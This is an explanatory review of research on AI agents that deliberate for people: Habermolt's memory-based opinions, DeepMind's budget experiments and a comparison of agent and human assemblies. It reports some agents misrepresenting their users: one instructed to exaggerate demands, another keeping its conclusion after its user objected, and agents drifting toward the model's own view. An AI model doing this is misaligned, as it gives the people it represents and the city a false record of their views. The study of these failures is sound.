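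The user can send her agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her in depth on the topic and updates its memory. The agent can also join deliberations on its own through a "heartbeat", a check that runs as often as she chooses. At each heartbeat, it looks through the open deliberations, picks those for which it judges its memory of her sufficient, and writes an opinion for each from that memory without contacting her.

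Under the prompt, the agent must write two to four sentences, stating the user's position in the first and her strongest reason in the second. It must not use "however" or other hedges, or present both sides. If the user's position is unclear from the memory, the agent should say that it has no clear position. These rules are meant to prevent bland opinions, but they suit some people better than others. The resident's agent would probably write that the driving charge is unfair to shift workers, and leave out the exemption she could accept and her worry about the air outside the school.

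Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose group statements. Every agent ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method determines the winner. Deliberations have no rounds, so a new statement can arrive weeks after the resident's agent submitted its ranking. The platform then puts the new statement in the middle of that ranking. Until the agent moves it at a later heartbeat, its position may not reflect anyone's judgement.

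### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues wanted to know whether opinions written from memory represent users as well as those written after an interview on the topic. They measured the cosine similarity between opinions within each deliberation, but did not compare the opinions with what users thought.

To calculate it, an embedding model first turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b,

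cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. If two opinions had the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), their similarity would be 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Standard deviation | Opinions |
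|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, on its own | 0.745 | 0.117 | 766 |
| On software outside the platform | 0.747 | 0.095 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 0.077 | 33 |

Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after an interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in one deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a memory that Low and colleagues count as substantial, though their threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

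Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more similar to others. Across 772 opinions, the correlation between memory length and similarity was +0.15. Low and colleagues point out that people with long profiles may be a narrower group. Length is also a poor measure of relevance. A memory can contain pages about the resident's working life and nothing about AI regulation, much like the hour-long interviews that did not help Su and colleagues predict people's choices in dilemmas.

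Low and colleagues suspect that when an agent doesn't know something about its user, it gives the model's default answer instead. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that when models predicted people's personality scores from their writing, the predictions often stayed close to the population average or to the model's prior expectations. Habermolt agents that users ran on other software probably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as alike, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

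### Why similarity is weak evidence of fidelity

Cosine similarity depends much more on a text's topic than on which side it takes. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two nearly identical sentences that score 0.96, then 0.98 after one of them is negated. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tests how well three embedding models find arguments for or against a claim. In one test, 39.7% of the best model's results were on the topic but took the wrong side. The resident and a supporter of the charge could therefore get a high score because both write about drivers, buses and fares. A topic interview could lower the score by adding personal details, even if no one's position changed.

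The comparison is also lopsided. It covers 906 of the 2,404 opinions, and only 33 of those followed a topic interview. If those 33 came from 11 deliberations with three interviews each, they would provide 33 pairs to compare, while the deliberation with 54 opinions provides 1,431.

Users also chose when to be interviewed. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users could not explain a marked gap on their own, but this seems too strong. People who ask for an interview may have more unusual views, or may choose topics on which opinions vary more. Either would make their opinions less similar even if the interview had no effect. To test whether it does, the platform could invite a random half of the users in a deliberation to be interviewed before their agents joined.

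Even a perfect measure of similarity would not measure whether the opinions match the users' actual views. If ten cleaners oppose the charge because of the five o'clock shift, their opinions should be alike when reported accurately. An agent that invented a different reason for each cleaner would make the opinions more varied but less accurate.

The repeated opening is harder to dismiss, because people who agree rarely start with the same four words. It suggests that the model supplied the wording, perhaps because it was instructed to begin with a clear claim, though the positions may still have matched the users' views. Giving an agent another user's memory and having it write the opinion again would test whether the memory matters. If the opinion barely changes, the memory contributed little. To check whether the opinion matches the user's own, she would have to write hers before seeing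 the agent's.

### Agreeable statements and specific ones

The group statement has to be one that participants recognise as their own and that a policymaker can act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results.

For the first demand, the judge read each participant's profile and opinion and chose between the method's statement and a baseline statement that a model had written in one go from all the opinions. The score is the share of these comparisons in which the judge chose the method's statement, leaving out cases where its choice changed when the two statements were shown in reverse order. For the second, the judge rated how actionable the statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for text that reads like legislation.

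| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT / Claude) | Actionable, 1 to 5 (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one model call | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model call, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt: agents write and rank | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Habermolt's own method produced the most representative statements, and the prompt for specifics produced the most actionable ones. Methods that separated writing statements from ranking them did worse than having the same agents do both. Low and colleagues had expected problems with combining the two, because an agent might write to win instead of expressing its user's view.

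The driving charge shows why the two aims might conflict. "Traffic policy should be fair to shift workers" would score about 2 for actionability, because it gives a direction without specifics. "From 1 March, the city must exempt anyone whose shift starts before six" would score about 4, because it names who must do what and by when. The shopkeeper's agent could accept the first and object to the second.

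The size of the conflict depends on the judge. Low and colleagues write that agents do not recognise the specific statement as theirs. This fits GPT's scores, in which that statement lost to the baseline about three times out of four. On Claude's scores, it won 87% of the time, compared with 93% for Habermolt's, and was nearly twice as actionable. A city would probably choose the specific statement if it trusted Claude's scores, but would have a difficult choice if it trusted GPT's.

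Neither judge asked the users, or even their agents. Agreement between the judges wouldn't have shown that they were right. In a small study of court cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that AI judges were consistent with one another but not with human raters.

Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite Habermolt's winning statement to be more specific. That could work, but no agent would have ranked the new text, so it would need another vote. Telling agents to value specifics isn't enough. They already have instructions to rank vague statements low, and the winners still averaged only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5.

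### Few users correct their agents

Users can edit the memory and every opinion, ranking and statement their agent has submitted. They can also ask the agent to rewrite an opinion, or withdraw it. Because users are usually absent when their agents act, Habermolt emails each user weekly about one recent action. A language model chooses the action most likely to misrepresent the user.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but many probably never checked what their agent had submitted. Low and Duys say people don't check on their agent when the outcome of a deliberation changes nothing for them. Low and Duys had treated revision as an afterthought but now think it matters most, because an agent that nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

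The email has two weaknesses as a safeguard. It features one action a week, so if the resident's agent joins three deliberations a week, two thirds of its opinions never appear in it. The model also checks each action against the stored memory. If the memory wrongly records that she opposes all new costs for drivers, an opinion against a bridge toll will match it and look safe.

Low and colleagues collected only 15 critiques in which users told their agent what was wrong, about half of them after a one-off reminder email. Some users softened a claim, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others wanted a second position acknowledged too, and one couldn't understand the expert prose. The first two kinds of complaint concern qualifications that the opinion prompt discourages. The agents may have had information about these doubts but left it out because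 they were following instructions.

Asking the agent for a rewrite did not always help. Users made the 15 critiques in 12 exchanges, and in three of these the user saved nothing. In one of these three, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of a world government. The other nine exchanges ended in a saved opinion, but in two of them the user had added substantial text by hand.

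### A mistake or a change of mind

When a user corrects the memory, the agent uses the new version in future deliberations, but its earlier contributions don't change. If the false entry about drivers has already shaped opinions on parking fees and a bridge toll, the resident has to find and fix both herself. The more active her agent has been, the more work this takes. Even after she fixes them, other agents may have already used her old opinion in their own statements. The platform recounts the rankings after an edit but doesn't rewrite those statements.

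Correcting old contributions automatically would require knowing why she made the edit, which Habermolt's record of the edit doesn't show. Suppose in June she deletes the sentence about accepting the charge with an exemption. If her agent misunderstood her in May, everything it based on that sentence was wrong from the start and needs correcting. If she changed her mind in June, the May contributions were accurate at the time, and only the deliberations still open need a new opinion.

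Low and colleagues suggest asking users whether they changed their mind or are correcting a mistake. *VehicleMemBench* (2026), a memory test for in-car assistants, already makes this distinction. It requires a system to keep an old preference on record after a change of mind, but to remove it if it was a mistake.

The question is easy to ask and worth adding, but users won't always know the answer. The resident might have had no opinion on a £60 monthly cap until she read the one her agent had written. If she then corrected it, the agent would not have misunderstood her, nor would she have changed her mind, so the form should include a third option, such as "I hadn't thought about this before".

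### Memory in separate units

Low and colleagues propose replacing the free-text document with separate units that users can inspect and edit one at a time, and that the system can trace to the contributions they shaped. The resident's memory might then look like this:

| Item | Source | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Her cleaning shift began at five, before the first bus | Her words, May | Driving charge |
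| 2. Could probably live with the charge if early and night shifts were exempt | Her answer to a question, May | Driving charge |
| 3. Opposes all new costs for drivers | The agent's inference, May | Parking fees, bridge toll |
| 4. Worries about the air outside her daughter's school | Her words, May | Nothing so far |

The second column separates what she said from what the agent concluded, as *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends for AI companions. She can see that she never said item 3 herself. If she marks it as a mistake, the system can find the opinions on parking fees and the bridge toll, draft new ones and ask her to approve them. The table also shows that her agent has never mentioned the air outside the school, an omission that would be easy to miss in a page of text.

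If the resident rejects the charge in June even with an exemption, the system should close item 2 instead of deleting it, and add her new position. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial memory system that works this way. It links each fact to the messages it came from and stores both when the fact holds and when the system learned it. The two dates matter if she changes her mind in June but doesn't tell the agent until August. Any vote the agent cast for her in July would be out of date, even though it had not misread anything she had told it.

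Some evidence suggests that such records help. Reglos correctly answered 78.1% of questions about information a user had asked the system to forget, compared with 61.3% for the best of three rivals, though the company that makes Reglos ran the test. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) found that, in some tests, dividing a person's survey answers into separate profiles predicted new answers better than using a free-form profile of the same length. Neither study involved agents that deliberate for people.

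An agent can use a memory incorrectly even when it is stored well. In 31% of the failures that Yang, Yuan and colleagues traced, the model had already been given the information it needed. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the system that dealt best with changing preferences still relied on an outdated one in 25.7% of cases. The resident's agent could likewise repeat her May position even when given her June one as well.

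The third column is the hardest to fill. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording which memories an agent retrieved and which outputs they led to. But if the agent reads the whole memory each time, the record will list every item next to every opinion. To test whether item 3 mattered, the system could rewrite the opinion on the bridge toll without it and see whether the position changes. It would have to repeat this several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the memory stays the same.

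With separate units, the agent can make better use of the little attention users give, although the units do not make users come back. Before the agent first applies item 3 to a new subject, it could ask, "Do you oppose the bridge toll as well, or only charges that hit people on early shifts?" The resident could answer in a few seconds instead of having to find and correct an opinion later.

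## Google DeepMind's test of agents on AI safety budgets

Few Habermolt users corrected their agents, so the platform provides little evidence about how an agent's behaviour changes a decision or how people feel about being represented. Anthis and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, studied both questions in three experiments. Language models played both the people and their agents in the first two, and the third involved 746 real people.

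### A thousand discussions that ended early

In the first experiment, groups of five agents wrote rules for AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. The agents spoke for 368 invented people, whose life stories a model had written. Each agent interviewed its persona and then sent the group one message per round. After every round, the Policy Writer revised a list of three to ten rules. It could end the discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth.

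It ended all 1,000 discussions after the fifth, because the agents already agreed. The lists had a lot in common, and 916 of them required human approval for some kinds of action. Anthis and colleagues highlight a more original idea, a rule protecting agents that report problems, which appeared in only 35 lists.

The researchers showed the personas their own group's list and lists from groups they had not been in. The personas found the rule they most wanted in 90% of cases with their own group's list and in 69% with the others. They rated how well the lists represented them at 4.65 out of 5 for their own group's and 3.97 for the others. Having an agent in the group helped, but the personas would have been fairly satisfied without one.

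The task made agreement easy, because five agents can fill a list of ten rules without any of them having to give up a favourite. The prompt also told the agents to aim for a positive outcome. Five real people with strong views on AI might have needed more than five rounds.

### Dividing a budget

To create real conflict, the team next had agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others. One of the six topics was AI and privacy, where the priorities were requiring consent to use personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data.

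Each persona stated its preferred budget before the discussion. The researchers then measured how close the final budget came to it:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |preferred share − final share|

If a persona wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80 out of 100. The formula halves the total because every point that one priority loses goes to another. A score of 80 means 20% of the money would have to move to give the persona what it wanted.

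An even split would score 80 for this persona whether or not it had an agent, so a high score doesn't prove that the agent achieved anything. A better test compares the persona's own group with other groups that discussed the same topic. Anthis and colleagues report this comparison for a follow-up experiment with 6,000 discussions, in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models. Average similarity was 75.0 for a persona's own group and 68.8 for other groups, so having an agent in the discussion raised the average by 6.2 points.

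The paper does not compare the final budgets with a simple average of the five preferred budgets, so it is unclear whether the discussion achieved anything that collecting preferences on a short form and averaging them would not.

### What gave an agent more influence

The main budget experiment had 5,947 discussions, after the researchers dropped 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research. They randomly varied six things about each agent. Four were instructions from the persona about how long to make messages, how cooperative to be, whether to argue with logic or with simple and emotional appeals, and whether to state the persona's preferred percentages. The other two were the agent's place in the speaking order and the model it ran on.

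Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated numbers or spoke later. Arguing more logically made no significant difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large had the least. There were no significant differences among those based on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

The Gemini experiment confirmed the pattern, and the table shows the size of each effect in that experiment. The first two rows are based on the assumption that the average effect per word and per point of cooperativeness holds across the whole range.

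| Change to the agent | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Cooperativeness of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

If the first three effects are additive, a persona that gives its agent the most effective instructions gains about 9 points more than one that gives the least effective instructions. This difference is larger than the 6.2 points a persona gains on average from having an agent in the discussion.

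Some of this advantage may be fair, because a longer message has room for more reasons. Anthis and colleagues also point out that people with detailed or firm views could reasonably want an agent that says more and concedes less. But the researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the personas behind the long messages did not, on average, care more about the topic than the others, and they gained influence because of how their agents wrote.

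The advantage of being uncooperative is surprising because it did not appear in two tests of bargaining agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

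A likely reason for the difference is that a buyer can walk away from an unpleasant seller, whereas every budget discussion produces a budget. The Policy Writer has to reflect what everyone said, so an agent loses nothing by refusing to compromise.

### Does exaggeration pay?

Anthis and colleagues told some agents to wait for the first draft and then exaggerate by asking for more than their persona wanted. If the persona wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the agent was supposed to demand 100%. Exaggerating worked better than giving no numbers, but stating the true numbers worked best.

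This result is encouraging but doesn't prove that honesty is the best strategy. Agents with the true numbers could state them in the first round, while the exaggerating agents had to wait for a draft, so the difference may be due to timing. In the Gemini experiment, the honest agents' lead was only 0.3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

The rule for combining views also matters, because it can encourage people to exaggerate. Suppose one resident wants a driving charge of £5, another wants £9, and the city takes the average, £7. The first can bring the charge down to £5 by claiming to want £1, but the second can then bring it back to £7 by claiming to want £13. Neither has gained anything, and the city now has a false record of what each wants. A Policy Writer that reads people's reasons might discount extreme demands, but the researchers did not test what happens when every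 agent makes them.

### How much to tell your own agent

A person can also be strategic about how much to tell her own agent. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models this choice as a game between two people. Each agent starts with a default guess about what people want and moves closer to its user's view as she reveals more:

agent's expected position = λ × her view + (1 − λ) × default guess

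As a person reveals more information, the weight λ rises from 0 to 1, but she spends more time and gives up more privacy. The final decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person weighs how far that decision is from her view against how much she had to reveal.

The table applies the paper's model to three pairs of residents, assuming the agents guess by default that residents want a £6 charge. It uses the cost function from the paper's simulations.

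| What the two residents want | λ for each | Charge with agents | Charge if they speak for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 and £3 | 0.67 and 0.67 | £4.00 | £3.00 |
| £3 and £9 | 0.89 and 0.89 | £6.00 | £6.00 |
| £3 and £6 | 0.81 and 0 | £4.78 | £4.50 |

The two residents who agree end up with a charge that neither wants, because each saves effort by relying on the other. The two opponents reveal more, since each has to counter the other, and they get the same result as in person. In the last row, one resident happens to want exactly what the agents assume by default. He reveals nothing and still gets a charge closer to his own view than if both had spoken for themselves. The other has to give up privacy to be represented at all. If the default comes from a language model with political leanings, people who share those leanings have the same advantage.

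The model is very simple. It has two people and a single number to decide, and people can withhold information but not lie. Its conclusion that nobody reveals everything follows directly from the assumption that revealing everything carries an infinite penalty.

Still, it predicts that people say less to their agents when they expect others to agree with them, which researchers could test with real interviews. The resident might not bother to explain the five o'clock shift if she thinks other cleaners will. If they all think so, none of their agents will mention it.

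### Better agents for some people

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines agentic inequality as the gaps in power and outcomes that can arise when some people have no agent, or have fewer or worse agents than others. For example, in two of *Project Deal*'s four parallel markets, researchers randomly gave employees either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. In simulated consumer markets, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more.

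The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated deals made by the two as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred what the weaker model got them. A weak agent would be even harder to spot in a policy discussion, where there are no prices to compare.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies, a basic service for everyone and a rule that agents deal only with agents of similar ability, but argues that the problem probably won't be easy to solve. The second remedy would suit a market better than a public consultation, where it would put residents with weak agents in a separate discussion. It would make more sense for a city to give everyone the same model.

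People would still differ in how well they use it. *Agentic Interactions* reports that people vary significantly in "machine fluency", its term for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's goals. The city could reduce the effect of these differences by setting a common message length, rotating the speaking order and asking everyone for their preferred percentages on a form. Anthis and colleagues also suggest speaking budgets, such as ten turns that each agent can use when it likes, but have not tested them. It is harder to make agents equally cooperative, because some residents will have good reasons to want a firm one.

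### Speaking, being represented or leaving it to one AI

For the third experiment, the team recruited a sample of Americans online to match the US population on age, gender, race and political affiliation. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one, direct discussion, the participant joined a text chat with the Policy Writer and four agents that played invented people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the same kind of chat. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant, read interviews with four invented people and wrote the budget alone.

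At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, the AI representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. According to the paper's summary, representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, but this figure comes from only one of the three satisfaction measures. The table gives each process's lead over the single AI in standard deviations, and the last column divides the first lead by the second.

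| Measure | Lead of the AI representative | Lead of direct discussion | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three processes at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

The satisfaction questionnaire comes from research on product usability and includes questions such as whether a process is "pleasant to use". The comparison at the end is probably more useful to a city choosing between the processes, because participants had tried all three by then. On that measure, representatives recovered 58% of the gap.

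These percentages also depend on the single AI being a weak alternative. If participants had liked it better, both leads would have shrunk by the same amount, and the representative's share would have been smaller.

The paper reports 82% for fairness, presumably from unrounded figures. The representative and direct discussion did not differ significantly, and the confidence interval for direct discussion's lead ran from −0.01 to 0.12. Participants were therefore about as willing to call the procedure fair when an agent spoke for them, even though they would rather have spoken themselves.

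### What participants missed

Participants generally felt that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't say. Differences in these ratings explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. This suggests that a more accurate agent would not make people much happier to be represented by one, though if nearly everyone gave high ratings, the ratings varied too little to explain much.

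The ratings also do not show that the agents were accurate, because nobody compared what they said with what the participants would have said in the same discussion. People often approve text written in their name without much scrutiny, as they did with values cards.

Some participants complained that they had no agency in the discussion "despite the short interview". One felt that their agent "was steamrolled", and others wanted people to be involved after the beginning too. The setup explains much of this. The agent asked the participant how they would divide the money, and then only two more questions. It then sent the group three messages, most of them 5 to 15 words long, so it had about 45 words at most to explain the participant's view.

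Speaking for oneself also had drawbacks. One participant found it hard to keep up with the AI agents. People who want to stay in the discussion could instead use an agent as an assistant. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tests two such roles in negotiations: an advisor that recommends the next move and a coach that comments on the user's own plan.

None of the participants talked with other people, so when asked to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans, they had to imagine the discussion. They were evenly divided. The experiment therefore can't show whether a city's residents would be happy to send an agent to a town hall meeting. The participants were also people who take online surveys, and those who used AI more or thought better of it were more satisfied with all three processes.

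The survey asked about three dangers, and respondents worried more about manipulation than about bias or a loss of diversity in the discussion. About 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Among the benefits, they were most excited about having an agent that could handle technical subjects.

The study also offers some evidence on whether people change their minds when an agent deliberates for them. Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their answers changed by an average of 15.4 points after they took part in the discussion directly and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. But participants followed their agent's discussion as it happened and rated it after each round, which someone who sends an agent to save time would not do. Part of the change may also be ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not measure because it had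 no control group.

### Should the agent defend or adapt?

The agents in this experiment could change the position they argued for, especially if the discussion disproved one of the participant's reasons. They had to present any such change as a guess about what the participant would think, and they could not accept or reject a proposal on the participant's behalf.

Afterwards, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 10 whether an agent should defend their opinions or adapt them. Half saw the options in reverse order to guard against response-order effects. Participants also said whether their own agent had been firmer or more flexible than they would have been. Anthis and colleagues draw no conclusion from these answers. Even a clear majority for either approach would not determine what an agent should do for a particular person, and it would be easy to ask each user before the discussion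 starts.

Indirect evidence suggests that people like firm agents. The researchers randomly assigned each participant's agent a cooperativeness score. An agent with a score of 1 was supposed to concede only to an objectively stronger argument, while one with a score of 10 could openly change its position. Participants with less cooperative agents rated being represented by an agent more favourably relative to speaking for themselves. The score also covered friendliness and willingness to compromise, so this result doesn't show which of these traits participants cared about.

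If uncooperative agents please their users and also win them a better budget, most people have good reason to ask for an uncooperative agent. Once everyone has one, nobody gains an advantage, and agreement becomes harder to reach. The resident would lose too, because an agent that never compromises may not get her the exemption.

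## Whether different views survive discussion among agents

An agent that never compromises may block an agreement, but one that agrees too easily is no better. If residents' agents start with much the same opinion, or drift into one that few residents hold, the city learns little from their discussion. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five agents with human citizens' assemblies on the same 12 topics. The agents argued politely and well, but their views varied only about a third as much as people's.

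### Shared reasons and shared conclusions

Flechtner's main measure is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policies. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. One consideration was that the road damages the coral reefs below it, and the policies ranged from laying bitumen on the road to closing it.

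The index is based on the idea that two people should agree on the policies about as much as they agree on the considerations. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their rankings of the policies. Both run from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). The difference between the two correlations measures how inconsistent the pair's conclusions are with their reasons.

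Three people in the driving-charge dispute might have these correlations:

| Pair | Considerations | Policy rankings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident and cyclist | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Resident and shopkeeper | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cyclist and shopkeeper | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The resident and the shopkeeper disagree about nearly everything, but their gap is small because their different conclusions fit their different reasons. The resident and the cyclist share most of their reasons and still rank the policies very differently, so one of them may have overlooked something the other could explain. The formula combines the gaps:

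DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × Σ |correlation of considerations − correlation of rankings|

Here the gaps add up to 0.9, so the index is 1 − (2 / 3) × 0.9 = 0.4.

The index can fall below −1, although Flechtner says that it runs from −1 to 1. If two people rate every consideration alike and rank the policies in opposite orders, their gap is 2 and the index is 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a scale on which random answers score about 0 and most groups score between 0 and 1, so the wrong minimum matters little in practice. Comparing scores across studies needs more care, because *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, offers both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula.

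The Daintree jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before they met, the 12 jurors agreed on many considerations but not on what to do about the road, which Niemeyer and colleagues blame on misleading campaigns by both sides. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums the researchers studied. The gains were largest where organisers first helped participants form a group, for example by having them write their own rules for the discussion.

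A high score does not require consensus, so the index is useful for judging discussions that end in disagreement. Flechtner suggests using it on the Habermas Machine, because people's approval of a group statement cannot show whether they worked through their differences or the machine produced wording that suited everyone. But five people with identical answers would also score a perfect 1, so Flechtner also measures spread, the average distance between participants' full sets of answers.

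### Polite discussions among similar agents

The study ran 11 model configurations five times on each of the 12 topics under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs. Nine configurations used a single model, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, for all five agents, and two mixed models from different companies. In a third of the runs, the agents filled in the survey twice without talking, which shows how much their answers change without discussion. The other 1,320 runs were discussions of two rounds each.

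In half of these, the prompt only told the agents to deliberate as members of a citizens' assembly. In the other half, it also told them to give reasons, consider other perspectives and not rush to a consensus. Neither prompt gave an agent a view of its own to represent.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
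| Spread before the discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in spread | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

Software scored the discussion on qualities such as respect and giving reasons. The human scores come from a deliberative poll on European politics, and the other human figures from 407 members of the 12 assemblies. The agents' gain in the index was measured with the more detailed prompt. With the basic prompt, the gain was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

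Even the larger gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.076. The agents did best on concrete local questions. Their score rose by about 0.24 on what to do with an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that discussion among agents fails where people most need it, though with only 12 topics this pattern is only suggestive.

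The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair. Assembly members typically hear from experts, read briefing materials and talk for a day or more, while the agents got a topic and two turns each. The agents may also have had less room to improve. Flechtner suspects that models start with a shared understanding of the issues because they learned from similar data. If so, their scores could have been high before the discussion, and a small gain would be weak evidence of how well they reason together.

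The figures for spread are harder to explain away. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting spread only to about 9.5, half the human figure. Discussion then brought people slightly closer together and moved the agents slightly further apart, but the agents' spread was still less than 40% of the human figure. In the transcripts, agents seldom defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to disagree, they were usually developing different parts of the same position.

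One would expect little variety from five copies of a model that have nobody in particular to represent. This matters for AI representatives because agents that do have a user may also show little variety. The similar opinions on Habermolt and the narrow range of survey answers from interview-based agents suggest this.

### Giving the agents different views

Flechtner also ran a pilot in which the agents did have views to defend. It consisted of 60 discussions covering three topics (the Fremantle bridge, Australia's energy supply and Swiss healthcare) and two models.

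The personas came from real survey answers. For each topic, software sorted assembly members into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. It then picked the five considerations that most distinguished each cluster from the average. A model turned each set of five into a profile of six to eight sentences, without age, occupation or other personal details. In one profile, the persona opposed widening the Fremantle bridge and called it "the living spine of our collective memory".

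A second model read only the profile and guessed which considerations it was based on. A guess counted as correct only if it also identified whether the cluster rated that consideration high or low. If fewer than three of the five were correct, the first model rewrote the profile. Each profile took about six attempts. Each discussion then included one agent for each of the five clusters.

The agents now started with a spread of 27.7, compared with about 7.5 without personas and 18.8 among people. They probably overshot because every cluster got one agent regardless of its size. On healthcare, the largest cluster had 21 people and the smallest had one. On energy, three of the five agents together represented only five of the 29 people. A city that chose agents this way would hear every viewpoint but get a false idea of how common each one is.

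| Change during the discussion | Persona agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Agreement on policy rankings | −0.008 | +0.104 |
| DRI | −0.058 | +0.099 |

Only the agents' first figure is statistically significant. The human agreement figures cover the pilot topics, while the human index figure covers all 12 assemblies.

Flechtner reads this as a reversal of how people deliberate. He argues that people bring their preferences into line with shared considerations, whereas the agents adjusted their considerations to fit their preferences. The figures don't support this well. People's agreement on considerations also rose, by slightly more than the agents' did. And if the agents had fitted their considerations to their preferences, the index, which measures that fit, should have gone up.

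A simpler explanation for the unchanged rankings may be that the agents were following instructions. Each agent's prompt included the instruction "Adopt this viewpoint consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions." Flechtner had sorted people by considerations alone so that agents would work out their own policy preferences. But the model that wrote the profiles also had to describe which policies each viewpoint would support or oppose, so each agent's prompt contained both a policy position and an instruction to keep it. In the second survey, the agents also saw their earlier answers.

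Five agents with opposing views talked for two rounds, and their policy rankings became no more alike on average. This is moderately good news for AI representatives, because it suggests that detailed instructions can keep agents' positions distinct, at least in a short discussion. But an agent told to be consistent may also ignore an argument that would have changed its user's mind.

### Drift towards the model's own view

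Other studies have found that assigned views do fade. Flechtner cites *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that agents playing particular people become more alike as they debate, and their opinions shift towards the model's baseline. He also cites work from 2025 and 2026 in which simulated societies tended towards unanimity and unrealistic positivity, while real people stayed divided.

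Drift of this kind undermines representation more than ordinary persuasion does. If the shopkeeper's agent wins over the resident's agent with a good argument, the resident can at least read and judge that argument. But if both agents drift towards what the model would have said anyway, they may reach an agreement based on neither person's views, and the transcript would look much the same as if one agent had persuaded the other.

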